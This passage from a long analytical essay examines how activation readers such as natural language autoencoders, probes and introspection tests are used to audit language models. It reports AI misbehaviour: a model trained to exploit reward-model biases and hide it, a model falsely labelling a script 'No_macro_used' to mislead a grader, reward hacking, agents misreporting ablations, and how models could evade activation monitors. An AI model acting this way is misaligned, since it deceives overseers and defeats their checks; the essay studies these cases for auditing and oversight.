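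Vitenko then averaged each edit over 35 places in a single solution and applied the average to new problems. The averaged continue edit shortened the model's output by 45.8% on 1,319 school maths problems and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. The averaged doubt edit didn't clearly increase doubt at any of three strengths, but subtracting the averaged continue edit raised the number of doubting paragraphs from 28.7 to 53.2 per solution. All 35 places came just before the model doubted itself, so Vitenko suggests that the activations may already have contained most of what the doubt edit would add. The two averaged vectors were also almost perpendicular, although their texts have roughly opposite meanings. An auditor therefore can't assume that a vector made from an edit will have the effect that the edit's text describes.

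Even when steering works, the result is mainly evidence about the reconstructor. Δ depends only on the two texts, whoever wrote them. If Opus had been planning some other rhyme and the verbalizer had wrongly written "rabbit", changing the word to "mouse" would have produced exactly the same vector. Vitenko acknowledges not having tested whether the verbalizer is needed, since the reconstructor might produce a similar direction from handwritten texts. The steering worked even though this NLA explained the model's reasoning rather badly. Its FVE on reasoning was only 0.30, and in Vitenko's example the explanation quotes a sentence that the model never wrote.

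Researchers could separate the two by making the same edit to an invented explanation. If the steering worked equally well, its success would not be evidence that the original explanation was true.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) also warns that a vector can change an answer without recreating an activation the model would naturally compute. It recommends comparing the vector with the model's own activation for the target answer. For the couplet, that could mean finding a first line that Opus naturally follows with a line ending in "mouse", then checking whether the steered activation resembles the one at the end of that first line.

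### Agreement between readings

When auditors have no known answer and no experiment to run, they have to look for agreement. The cheapest kind is recurrence across tokens, which makes a claim more likely to be true. How much more likely depends on how often false claims recur, according to Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × P(recurrence | true) / P(recurrence | false)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of claims of a certain kind are true, odds of 3 to 7. A true claim appears in the explanation of any other nearby token 60% of the time, and a false one 20% of the time. An auditor checks the explanations of three other nearby tokens and finds the claim in all of them. If the tokens were independent, these three findings would multiply the odds by (0.6/0.2)³ = 27, raising them to 81 to 7, or a 92% chance that the claim is true.

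But neighbouring tokens share a context, so a false claim that suits the context will keep recurring. Suppose that a quarter of false claims recur as often as true ones, while the rest appear at only about 7% of other tokens. The average for false claims is still 20%. Finding a claim at all three tokens now rules out nearly all the random inventions but none of the plausible guesses. True claims are only about four times as likely as false ones to pass this test, and a claim that passes is 63% likely to be true. Checking more tokens doesn't help. If the claim recurred at nine tokens out of nine, an auditor who assumed independence would be more than 99.9% sure of it, but the correct probability would still be 63%.

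Checking whether a claim recurs is better at exposing random inventions than plausible guesses, and "the model suspects a test" is a plausible guess about almost any strange scenario. Changing the context can help. In the case where Opus replied in Russian to an English prompt, the explanations referred to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and Opus still replied in Russian. They also counted how often the explanations mentioned languages in five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The explanations mentioned the right language well before each switch and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. On Neuronpedia, anyone can try similar changes on two open models by editing a message, such as replacing "cat" with "dog", and reading the new explanation. The site also invites contributors to develop reliable tests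 of NLAs that aren't easy to game.

An NLA explanation can also be compared with the SAE features active in the same activation. An SAE doesn't share the verbalizer's writing habits, so when its features match the explanation, the verbalizer is less likely to have simply made it up. But both tools start from the same vector, so an SAE can't correct a detail that the vector doesn't contain. Using a language model to label the features and judge whether they fit the explanation adds another source of shared error, because that model may share the verbalizer's biases about what is plausible. Training together can matter a lot. Dingeto found that a reconstructor that hadn't trained with the verbalizer stopped relying on most of the verbalizer's coded claims.

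Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature affects a particular output, add evidence about causes. In the rigged calculator case, both the graph and the explanations indicated that Opus relied mainly on its own answer. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Opus had noticed the mismatch and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. The graph supports their account of where the number came from, but it doesn't test their conclusion about intent.

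The most independent confirmation came from the training data. The explanations of the Russian replies suggested that Opus took the user to be a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to suspect that some of its training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They later found such examples. Because the training data doesn't depend on the NLA or on any activation, the search could easily have found nothing. The examples are strong evidence about where the behaviour came from, but weaker evidence that Opus held a belief about the user, because a model could learn from them to switch languages without forming any view of the user's native language.

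## Whether a model can be trusted to read itself

When Anthropic builds an NLA for one of its Claude models, the verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of Claude. Claude also writes the warm-start summaries, and Claude models judge the finished explanations. Calling this circular can mean four things: the reader may be as hard to understand as the target, it may share the target's flaws, it may be able to answer from its own weights without the activation, or the models that grade its explanations may make the same mistakes it does. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. For example, a reader from an unrelated company wouldn't share the target's motives but would be just as opaque.

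### An opaque reader for an opaque model

If nobody can follow the reader model's computation, an auditor who relies on it has replaced one process nobody understands with another. The usual reply, in the spirit of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is that we can come to trust an instrument by checking its results, just as people used mercury thermometers successfully long before they had a correct theory of heat.

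Suppose a reader correctly reports the hidden goals of all 60 model organisms it is tested on. A reader with a 5% error rate would have only a 0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6% chance of doing this, so the true error rate is probably lower. But this estimate applies only to models like the ones tested. Researchers gave the model organisms their goals by fine-tuning, and a goal that emerged unplanned during a long training run may look different in the activations. Testing more model organisms of the same kind wouldn't show whether the reader can detect such a goal.

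There is no theory of when a reader will fail, as there is for a mercury thermometer, which stops working when mercury freezes at −39 °C. In one audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the target model had learned to exploit the biases of its reward model, the system that scores answers during training. Explanations from NLAs at the usual depth, two-thirds of the way through the model, referred to particular biases but never to the reward model. Those from an NLA trained on a layer just before the midpoint did refer to it. The researchers chose that layer because earlier work had found a relevant feature there, and the auditor of a new model wouldn't have that guidance.

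So the reply works for claims and models like those in the tests. It also works when the reader only supplies a lead that someone then confirms another way, as with the training examples behind the Russian replies. It is weakest for an unspoken motive in a model more capable than any researchers have tested, which is the case auditors worry about most.

### Flaws that a reader may inherit

A verbalizer copied from a deceptive target model might be deceptive too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that asking a model whether it suspects it is being tested relies on the model's honesty, whereas a verbalizer is rewarded for putting as much of the activation as possible into words. The verbalizer therefore "may report honestly even if the target model would have been dishonest".

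The reward discourages concealment only if the concealed information improves the reconstruction. Suppose a motive accounts for 1% of the variance in an activation, and answering with the average activation gives a squared error of 0.64, as in the earlier example. Reporting the motive perfectly would then raise the reward by at most 0.0064. Training can reinforce small advantages over many examples, but NLAs train mostly on ordinary documents, where a motive such as avoiding shutdown may hardly ever be active. A verbalizer that habitually left the motive out would lose no reward on most of these documents.

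The best evidence for the reply comes from the same audit. The target had learned to hide what it was doing from users. The NLA started from that model, yet its explanations revealed the secret, generally more often as training went on. So a habit of concealing things in conversation doesn't automatically carry over to the verbalizer. But this target had not learned to mislead readers of its activations. A harder test would use a target that knows about NLAs and has a reason to defeat them.

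Even an honest reader can miss the same errors as the target. If the target treats a false claim as fact, a copy of it probably will too, and the explanation may repeat the claim without noting that it is false. The reconstruction score wouldn't reveal this because the reconstructor is also a copy of the target.

Training the reader from an earlier version of the target would help with some of these problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically start their NLAs for new Claude models from versions that have had little or no reinforcement learning. The reader's weights would then lack any motive that the target acquires later, but both models would still have anything that came from earlier training.

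### Recalling instead of reading

The audited model had trained on planted documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. The NLA was not trained on these documents, but its explanations still referred to reward-model bias, and some named the Oxford study, even for prompts as general as "What is your hidden goal?"

The information may have come from the verbalizer's own weights rather than the activations, because the verbalizer started from the target's weights and so inherited what the target had learned from the documents. For example, one of the listed biases was a preference for chocolate in recipes. If the target put chocolate in an omelette, its activation might have represented only the chocolate, and the verbalizer might have supplied the study from its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA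 training drawing out the model's latent knowledge, which is consistent with either source.

The difference between layers is some evidence against recall. If a reminder were enough for the verbalizer to recall the study, it should have done so at the later layer too, since the NLAs there mentioned particular biases. Earlier research had also failed to find features for reward-model bias at later layers. But the NLAs came from separate training runs, and how often they mention a given concept can vary for other reasons. References to reward-model bias jumped halfway through training, and the researchers can't explain why.

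A proper control would vary the reader's starting weights and the source of the activations separately:

| Reader starts from | Activations come from | Prediction if it reads | Prediction if it recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | Audited model | Mentions reward-model bias | Mentions it |
| Audited model | Version without the documents | Doesn't mention it | Mentions it |
| Version without the documents | Audited model | Mentions it, perhaps vaguely | Doesn't mention it |
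| Version without the documents | Version without the documents | Doesn't mention it | Doesn't mention it |

Both models would have to process the same text, including the chocolate omelette. It would be most useful to pair a reader that has information about the study with activations from a model that doesn't, because any mention of the study would then have to come from the reader. The opposite pairing is harder to interpret, because a reader without that information might fail to identify the study even if the activation contained it.

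Readers answer both from their own knowledge and from the target's activations. The LatentQA reader that Millicent Li and colleagues tested sometimes answered with facts that it had learned and the target hadn't. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, an activation oracle found secret words that it couldn't have recalled, because it started from the original Gemma model, which had never learned them.

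Recall can still be useful to an auditor, because a reader that mentions the planted study reveals something true about the target's training. But the mention does not show that the target was using the study at the token in question.

### Language models grading language models

Anthropic used Claude models to write the warm-start summaries, judge claims and grade audit reports. If Claude models share a mistaken idea of what a model would be thinking in a strange situation, the summaries will contain it, the verbalizer will learn it and the judge may accept it. The danger is smaller when the judge only has to compare a claim with a document.

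People checked some of this work, including the grader for evaluation awareness, which agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of explanations. But a transcript counts as aware if even one of its 50 explanations is positive, so a small error rate per explanation can produce many false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary explanations, and its errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 78% of ordinary transcripts. It flagged 4% of the Claude Code transcripts, so its false-alarm rate on ordinary explanations must be far below 3%. This makes the comparison with real use a better check on the grader than the agreement figure.

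The audit grader had a weaker check. Two researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the grader's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs, and then made no further changes. Because they tuned the grader on these reports, its agreement with the researchers doesn't show how well it would agree with people on new reports. They also added a rule crediting reports that found the answer in the model's internals, which an earlier version had undervalued. The rule was reasonable, but it favours tools such as NLAs.

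Outside Anthropic, Li and colleagues report that the judge they used to score feature descriptions agreed with people 81.25% of the time. That agreement is high enough to distinguish a score of 76 from one of 40, but small differences between readers' scores may reflect the judge's biases.

AI agents used as researchers can also misreport their own work. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have done ablation studies, which switch off parts of a network to see what changes, when their code showed they had not. The speaker argues that automated interpretability needs automated evaluation, but that nobody yet has the tools to check the automated evaluators.

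A program can check some results without relying on a model's judgment, such as whether an oracle named the right secret word or whether steering changed an even number to an odd one. These results deserve more weight than a grader's opinion that an explanation is insightful.

### Whether models notice changes to their own activations

A trained reader receives an activation as input, but a more direct test of whether a model can read itself is to ask it about its own activations while it runs. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first appeared in 2025) describes such experiments on Claude models.

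Lindsey recorded a model's activation for the request "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted the average activation for other words to get a vector for that word's concept. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, then added the vector to its activations and asked whether it detected a thought and what it was about. A trial succeeded only if the model said it detected a thought before using the word, and then named the right concept. The order matters because a model steered towards oceans tends to write about oceans, and could work out what had happened by reading its own words.

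Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. Adding the vectors didn't make Opus say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

Most trials failed, though. The model often missed weak injections, and strong ones dominated its reply. In one trial with "ocean", the model answered that it detected nothing, then described the ocean as calm.

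Another experiment tested whether a model refers to its earlier activations without being asked to introspect. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", in the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the "bread" vector to the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model's account of its intention therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, and researchers could change the account by changing those activations.

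*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies, but the share that also named the right concept was at most 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The guesses weren't related to the injected concepts, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

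Some of the detections may not be introspection. At many layers, when a thought was injected into Qwen, it was as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had. Even at one of the layers where it was more likely to say this about itself, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected real injections at that layer more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald still think some of the detection is genuine.

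Smaller models don't seem able to report changes to their own computation without being trained to. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters by altering parts of their computation and asking whether anything had changed. Over more than 78,000 measurements, no model did better than chance. Yet linear probes on the same activations detected the change with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, so those activations contained information that the models' answers didn't reflect. A model fine-tuned to report such changes correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones.

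Some of the signal may be lost before it reaches the output. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in three open models, and in all three the signal weakened in the final layers. Lederman and Mahowald found that even when their models denied an injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did when there was no injection.

Training makes models much better at reading their own activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which light fine-tuning taught models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of concepts they hadn't trained on, with no false alarms. Training can also improve explanations that don't involve activations. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked a 7-billion-parameter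 model which word most influenced its verdict on a text's mood. Removing that word changed the verdict 12% of the time before training and 30% afterwards.

These results favour training a reader over relying on an ordinary model's account of what it was thinking. They don't show that a trained reader could report a motive. An injected concept is a single clean vector, often strong enough to disrupt the model's reply, and the experimenter knows what the vector means.

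### Readers from other models

An unrelated reader model would largely avoid inheriting the target's motives or recalling secrets from the target's training. *Meta-Models* (2024) was an early design for having one language model interpret another's activations. Transluce's planned oversight model is also separate from its target. But an unrelated model has to learn the format of the target's activations, and Qwen3-8B was much worse at explaining Llama's activations than Llama was.

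*A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, a forum post by tsogt from 29 November 2026, argues that weaker models can interpret stronger ones. It bases this on the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on large and varied data tend towards the same representation of the world. If that is true, a weak model's format is already close to the strong model's, and the weak model needs only a way to convert between the two.

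The best evidence for this appeared four days earlier. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*, tested whether one language model can use another's activations. Given "The capital of Germany is", a model answers "Berlin". The researchers took a second model's activation at the word "France", converted it, and put it in place of the first model's activation at "Germany". If the first model then answered "Paris", the transfer had worked. The conversion was

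ẑ = μ_B + s·R(z − μ_A)

where z is the second model's activation, μ_A and μ_B are the average activations of the second and first models, R is a rotation and s is a single number that adjusts the scale. The researchers calculated R and s directly from fewer than 5,000 facts.

Across 20 pairs of models, the transfer worked 41% of the time in the median pair, compared with 55% when a model received its own "France" activation. Random and shuffled rotations never worked more than 2.2% of the time. The transfer also worked from strong models to weak ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the intended answer 38% of the time with activations from a model about nine times its size, and 63% with its own.

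But Cheng and colleagues used only facts that both models could already recall, so the test doesn't show whether a weak model can read something it doesn't know. A strong model's plan for breaking into a server might involve ideas that a weak model can't express. The weak model also only had to complete a sentence, which is much easier than writing an explanation of the activation.

Convergence may also be incomplete. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, 2026) proved a version of the hypothesis for networks that, unlike language models, learn by matching two views of the same scene. By this account, language models come to share representations with vision models only through scale. If the same is true between language models, a small reader would have converged least. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, notes that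 many follow-up studies argue that the hypothesis doesn't always hold. Shared representations are also probably least useful for finding a quirk that only one model has.

A better conversion could still make outside readers more practical, as Li and colleagues found with Llama-3.1-70B. For now, an earlier model from the target's family is a reasonable compromise, since Llama-3-8B explained its successor as well as the successor explained itself. The earlier model would lack motives that arose only in the later one, though it might share older blind spots. An auditor could also use an unrelated reader alongside it and investigate where the two disagree.

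### Training a model against its readouts

During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, NLA explanations described the model as trying to mislead its grader. Penalising the model whenever such an explanation appears, as a developer might want to do, is a problem because the penalty depends on the explanation rather than the model's motive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gains 1 point by misleading the grader and loses 2 if the verbalizer's explanation mentions it. A model that stops misleading the grader gets 0. One that continues gets −1 if the explanation mentions it, but +1 if the model represents what it is doing in a form that the verbalizer describes as "careful formatting". Training rewards this last case most. The model doesn't have to understand the verbalizer or intend to fool it, because training keeps weight changes that happen to lower the penalty, whether they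 remove the motive or only disguise it.

Researchers have shown that models can learn to evade monitors that read their activations. A model could also evade an NLA, because the NLA can omit anything that adds little to the reconstruction. Retraining the NLA on the altered target model might recover the lost information, but if the new explanations also feed into the penalty, training again creates pressure to evade the NLA. Using explanations to choose which of several finished models to release creates the same kind of pressure, but it is much weaker because a choice among ten models offers far fewer chances to find one that evades the NLA than thousands of training steps do.

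Models also have some control over their activations without any extra training. Lindsey asked models to write a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and found the concept in their activations. When told not to think about the word, they represented it less strongly, but still more than usual. Promising a reward for thinking about it worked much like a direct instruction. This control is too crude to hide a thought completely, and the experiment didn't include a reader for the models to evade. Lindsey suggests that better introspection could make more advanced deception possible.

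Training a model to be readable isn't always dangerous. RECAP avoids the danger by taking its correct answers from the text, but no such answers exist for a model's motives.

A developer can instead use an explanation to find and fix the cause of a problem. Removing faulty training examples, such as those behind the Russian replies, doesn't reward the model for changing what the reader reports. Keeping one reader out of all training decisions also helps, because it leaves the developer with a check that the model hasn't been trained to pass.

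## What activation readers have found in audits, and what they cost

The clearest test of whether readers help auditors uses a model with a known flaw, because nobody has a list of a new model's real flaws to check the findings against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit the biases of its reward model. They gave an AI agent different sets of tools and counted how often it identified the cause of the model's odd behaviour.

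### An audit of a model with a planted motive

The target first learned from a large body of text that included synthetic documents about the invented Oxford paper. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught it to act on 47 of the 52 biases in the paper and to hide that it was doing so. Some of the 52 biases could hurt someone, such as a reluctance to tell people to see a doctor.

The auditing agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the paper that introduced this target. It could talk to the target and, depending on the run, use an NLA, use an SAE or search the target's training data. After one long investigation, it submitted a report on the root cause of the misalignment and the resulting behaviours it had found.

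To win, an agent had to establish in its report that the target had learned that its habits were documented biases of reward models. Listing odd behaviours wasn't enough. The agent could establish this by naming the Oxford study, finding training documents that described the biases, or showing that the target's internals represented its own behaviour as reward-model bias.

According to Anthropic, when agents had no access to training data, those with an NLA won between 12% and 15% of the time, while those without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply, and found explanations describing this as a known bias of reward models. Such explanations came most often from the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

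The NLA made the auditor at least four times as likely to succeed, but most audits still failed. If runs were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, ten runs would include at least one success 75% of the time, compared with 26% at a 3% chance. But the auditor would then have ten reports, most of them wrong, and would need some other way to identify a correct one.

The SAE didn't reliably raise the win rate in any setting. In earlier research on the same target, agents could win with an SAE trained on the planted documents, but not with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that training on the planted documents makes an SAE just a complicated way to search for incriminating documents, so they trained both the SAE and the NLA only on generic text. The resulting SAE had features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that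 connects them.

This comparison isn't quite even, because the NLA may have drawn on knowledge of the Oxford study in the weights it inherited, which the SAE didn't have. An auditor inside the company would normally build an NLA by copying the target's weights, so it could use such knowledge too.

### When searching the training data was enough

The NLA's value depended on what else the agent could use:

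| Training data the agent could search | Agents without an NLA | Effect of adding an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Won under 3% of audits | Raised wins to 12–15% |
| Both stages | Won less often than with first-stage data alone | Raised the win rate |
| First stage only | Did well with search alone | No benefit |

The agent did worse when it had more data. It seemed to assume that misalignment comes from the later stage of training, so when it had data from both stages, it mostly searched the data from the later one. With only the first-stage data, it typically searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the NLA as almost a distraction from this search strategy.

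A keyword search costs next to nothing compared with an NLA, so an auditor who has the training data should try it first. But outside auditors rarely have that data. Anthropic also points out that a real motive could come from extremely rare documents, or from no particular documents. This target is unusually easy to solve by search because an accompanying paper explicitly described the planted motive.

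NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of behaviours agents found, either. An agent still had to find a habit by talking to the target, and NLAs mainly helped it connect that habit to the idea of reward-model bias.

The win rates also depend on which layer the researchers chose. Explanations from NLAs at the usual depth never mentioned the reward model, so those NLAs would have been about as useful as the SAE. An auditor of an unfamiliar model could train NLAs at several layers, but each layer would need its own training run.

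In the AuditBench tests described earlier, activation oracles and other tools that read internals helped agents less than two cheaper tools that don't read activations. The models in those tests had many different hidden behaviours, so the NLA result, which comes from a single target, may not generalise.

### Findings from audits of Claude

Researchers had planted the motive for an auditor to find. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited models that Anthropic meant to release, they started instead from behaviour they couldn't explain. The NLA's value in these audits depends on how much it added to what they could already see and whether other evidence confirmed its output.

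The best evidence for NLAs comes from investigating why Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian and other wrong languages. The team used the NLAs' explanations to find training examples that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply. These examples independently confirmed the cause.

A language-detection program could have found the same examples with fewer resources. It would compare the languages of the prompt and reply in every training example and list the mismatches, without reading any activations. But someone has to think of running that check, and the idea came from the explanations.

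Opus 4.6 also showed a behaviour that the team called answer thrashing. On some maths problems, it repeatedly reached the right answer in its written working, such as 24, but kept stating a wrong one, such as 48, and appeared increasingly frustrated. The researchers already suspected that it had memorised problems with wrong answers in the training data, and they used an NLA to investigate. Because they had this hypothesis before using the NLA, the case is weaker evidence that NLAs lead auditors to ideas they wouldn't otherwise have had.

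An automated search for bad behaviour turned up the rigged calculator case and showed that Opus sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In this transcript, the system prompt said that tool outputs were hidden from the user but told Opus to report them accurately. An auditor reading only the conversation would see Opus withhold a result, which looks like deception. The explanations suggested a more innocent reason, that Opus had relied on its own earlier answer. Attribution graphs confirmed where the number came from but did not rule out an intention to deceive.

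Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend this order generally. An auditor first reads explanations to form a hypothesis, then tests it with a method that may take more effort.

The evidence is thinnest for Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, the model had to avoid using macros, but it used one and put a variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True", at the top of its script. The explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader, though the model's written output didn't mention a grader.

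Anyone who reads the script can see that the model broke the rule and that the label is false. A program that searches for macros would also catch the violation. The NLA adds only the motive, which nothing else in the transcript confirms. A model could also have written the label first, as a statement of intent, and then failed to follow it. The closest supporting experiment, with rewards for even numbers, used a different model and has other problems.

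### From single cases to whole audits

Running an NLA on all of a model's training transcripts would take too much compute, so Anthropic has screened them with tools that need less. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card (the safety report that Anthropic publishes with a model), describes a pipeline that flagged transcripts in which certain SAE features were unusually active, at the 99th percentile. It found episodes of manipulation and bypassing security. In one, a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

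According to the same summary, the method can confabulate, and Anthropic treated its output as solid evidence when a concept came up consistently at many positions. That standard is too lenient for claims about motives, because a plausible guess can recur as consistently as a true claim.

NLAs have been used regularly to measure evaluation awareness. Anthropic reports signs of it on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary chats. By November 2026, it was applying interpretability tools to every transcript in an automated audit. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that an investigator with such tools reviews each transcript of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for states such as evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect the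 state to a concrete choice the model made. For evaluation awareness, 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

The readouts now produce a published safety figure, which is a much bigger role than suggesting ideas to a researcher. cheema complains that the system card gives little idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in which direction or by how much. The scoring can't show this, because a model whose readout mentions both a test and a decision might have made the same decision without suspecting a test. To find out, Anthropic would have to change the suspicion, for example by steering, and compare the results.

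### The cost of reading a transcript

Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days of reinforcement learning on two machines with eight H100 chips each, or 576 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, that is about $1,700, not counting the warm start. An activation oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters needs only about 10 chip-hours. Most AI companies could easily afford either, but the cost rises with the size of the target model, and each NLA reads only one layer.

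An NLA takes a lot of computing to use. It generates about 500 tokens for every activation, and its verbalizer is as large as the target model, so each of those tokens takes roughly as much computing as one token from the target. Explaining every token in a transcript therefore takes about 500 times as much computing as producing the transcript.

For a rough cost in dollars, suppose the verbalizer's output costs the same as that of Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens and $8 per million input tokens. Then one explanation costs 2 cents, and a transcript of 10,000 tokens costs

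10,000 activations × 500 tokens × $40 / 1,000,000 = $200

The verbalizer's prompts add about $8. Anthropic's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, so these are estimates of scale only.

The cheaper alternative is to have a language model read and judge the transcript. Reading 10,000 tokens once costs 8 cents at Fable's input price. To illustrate the scale of a company-wide investigation, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) cites Anthropic's inquiry into its recent cybersecurity incidents, which involved 481 million transcripts. The last row of the table assumes that each transcript had only 2,000 tokens.

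| What the auditor checks | NLA explanations | Judge reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| 50 sampled tokens of a 10,000-token transcript | $1 | $0.08 |
| Every token of a 10,000-token transcript | $200 | $0.08 |
| Every token of a million-token transcript | $20,000 | $8 |
| Every token of 481 million short transcripts | $19 billion | $7.7 million |

Goodfire says even the judge is too expensive at this scale. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the practical limit for an NLA at around 10,000 tokens of a single transcript. Agent transcripts are often far longer, so an auditor has to choose which parts to read. Sampling 50 tokens lowers the cost to $1 but skips 99.5% of a 10,000-token transcript. In the blackmail test, a similar sample missed suspicions that the model had written down.

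Someone also has to read the explanations. The 5 million tokens for one transcript are about 3.75 million words, which would take a person 250 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A language model could read them for $40. It could also search or group them, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count as an advantage of plain-text explanations, but its summary might add errors.

An NLA is still cheaper than human labour. The researcher who spent 3.6 minutes on each neuron would need 600 hours to write 10,000 labels. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, each label would cost $3, compared with 2 cents for an NLA explanation. The comparison is imperfect because a person can label a neuron after looking at texts that activate it, but can't look at a whole activation and write down what it contains.

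Labels for neurons or features can also be reused. Choi and colleagues spent about $21,000 describing every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and anyone could then look up the descriptions for any transcript from that model. By the estimate above, the same money would pay for NLA explanations of about 105 transcripts, and each additional transcript would cost another $200. The Llama model is much smaller than Claude, so the exact number means little, but an auditor who reads many transcripts from one model has a reason to prefer reusable labels.

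### Probes that watch every token

Probes are so cheap that their cost hardly matters. An activation in Gemma-3-27B has about 5,400 numbers, so a linear probe needs about 11,000 multiplications and additions to score it. As a rule of thumb, a model does two such operations per parameter for each token it generates. A 500-token explanation from a verbalizer of this size therefore takes

500 × 2 × 27 billion = 27 trillion operations

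which is about 2.5 billion times as many as the probe needs. Someone has to train the probe first, but a company can then run it on every token of every transcript.

Goodfire built such probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. The researchers used simple, made-up coding examples to find a direction in the activations, taking the difference between two averages. To see what the direction meant, they looked for the passages of internet text that activated it most. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, and another described an image model that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Neither passage has much in common with the coding examples except cheating, so the direction probably represents something more general than a pattern in code.

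According to Goodfire, the probes catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the written reasoning, and they generalize well beyond their training data. The company found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three leading open models on three agent benchmarks. These rates are so high partly because the definition is broad and includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution, as well as more obvious cheating.

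For a known problem like this, an NLA would have to be much more useful than a probe to justify the extra resources it takes, and nobody has shown that it is. But an auditor who had never thought of reward-model bias would have had no reason to train a probe for it.

Running the NLA only on tokens that a probe flags would avoid most of the extra computation. If the probe flagged one token in 1,000, the extra computation would fall from 500 times the target's own to half of it. OpenAI has a similar arrangement without the NLA, in which classifiers check the activations at every token a model generates and pass on worrying cases for closer investigation. An NLA used this way would mostly find problems that someone had already built a probe for, so an auditor looking for unexpected problems would also have to run it on some tokens chosen at random.

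### Monitors in production

For most of the problems in this section, reading what the model wrote was an easy way to start. Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in priorities in December 2026, partly because, according to Lindsey, what models write may become less informative. As models become more capable, they can do more of their thinking without writing it down, and a monitor that reads only text can't check those unwritten steps. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

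These findings are about what the models can do. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning when allowed to, and a judge can read that reasoning for a few cents. But an auditor can't tell from the text alone whether any of the reasoning is missing.

The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of its main aims are to monitor misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. Lindsey considers them useful for catching what other monitoring may miss, but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

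Reliability is especially important for a monitor when misconduct is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one transcript in 10,000 contains real misconduct, and that a monitor catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million transcripts, it would catch 80 real cases, miss 20 and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. A second check could separate real alarms from false ones, but it couldn't recover the 20 missed cases. If other monitors are also in use, those misses matter less, and any real case that only this monitor catches is a gain.

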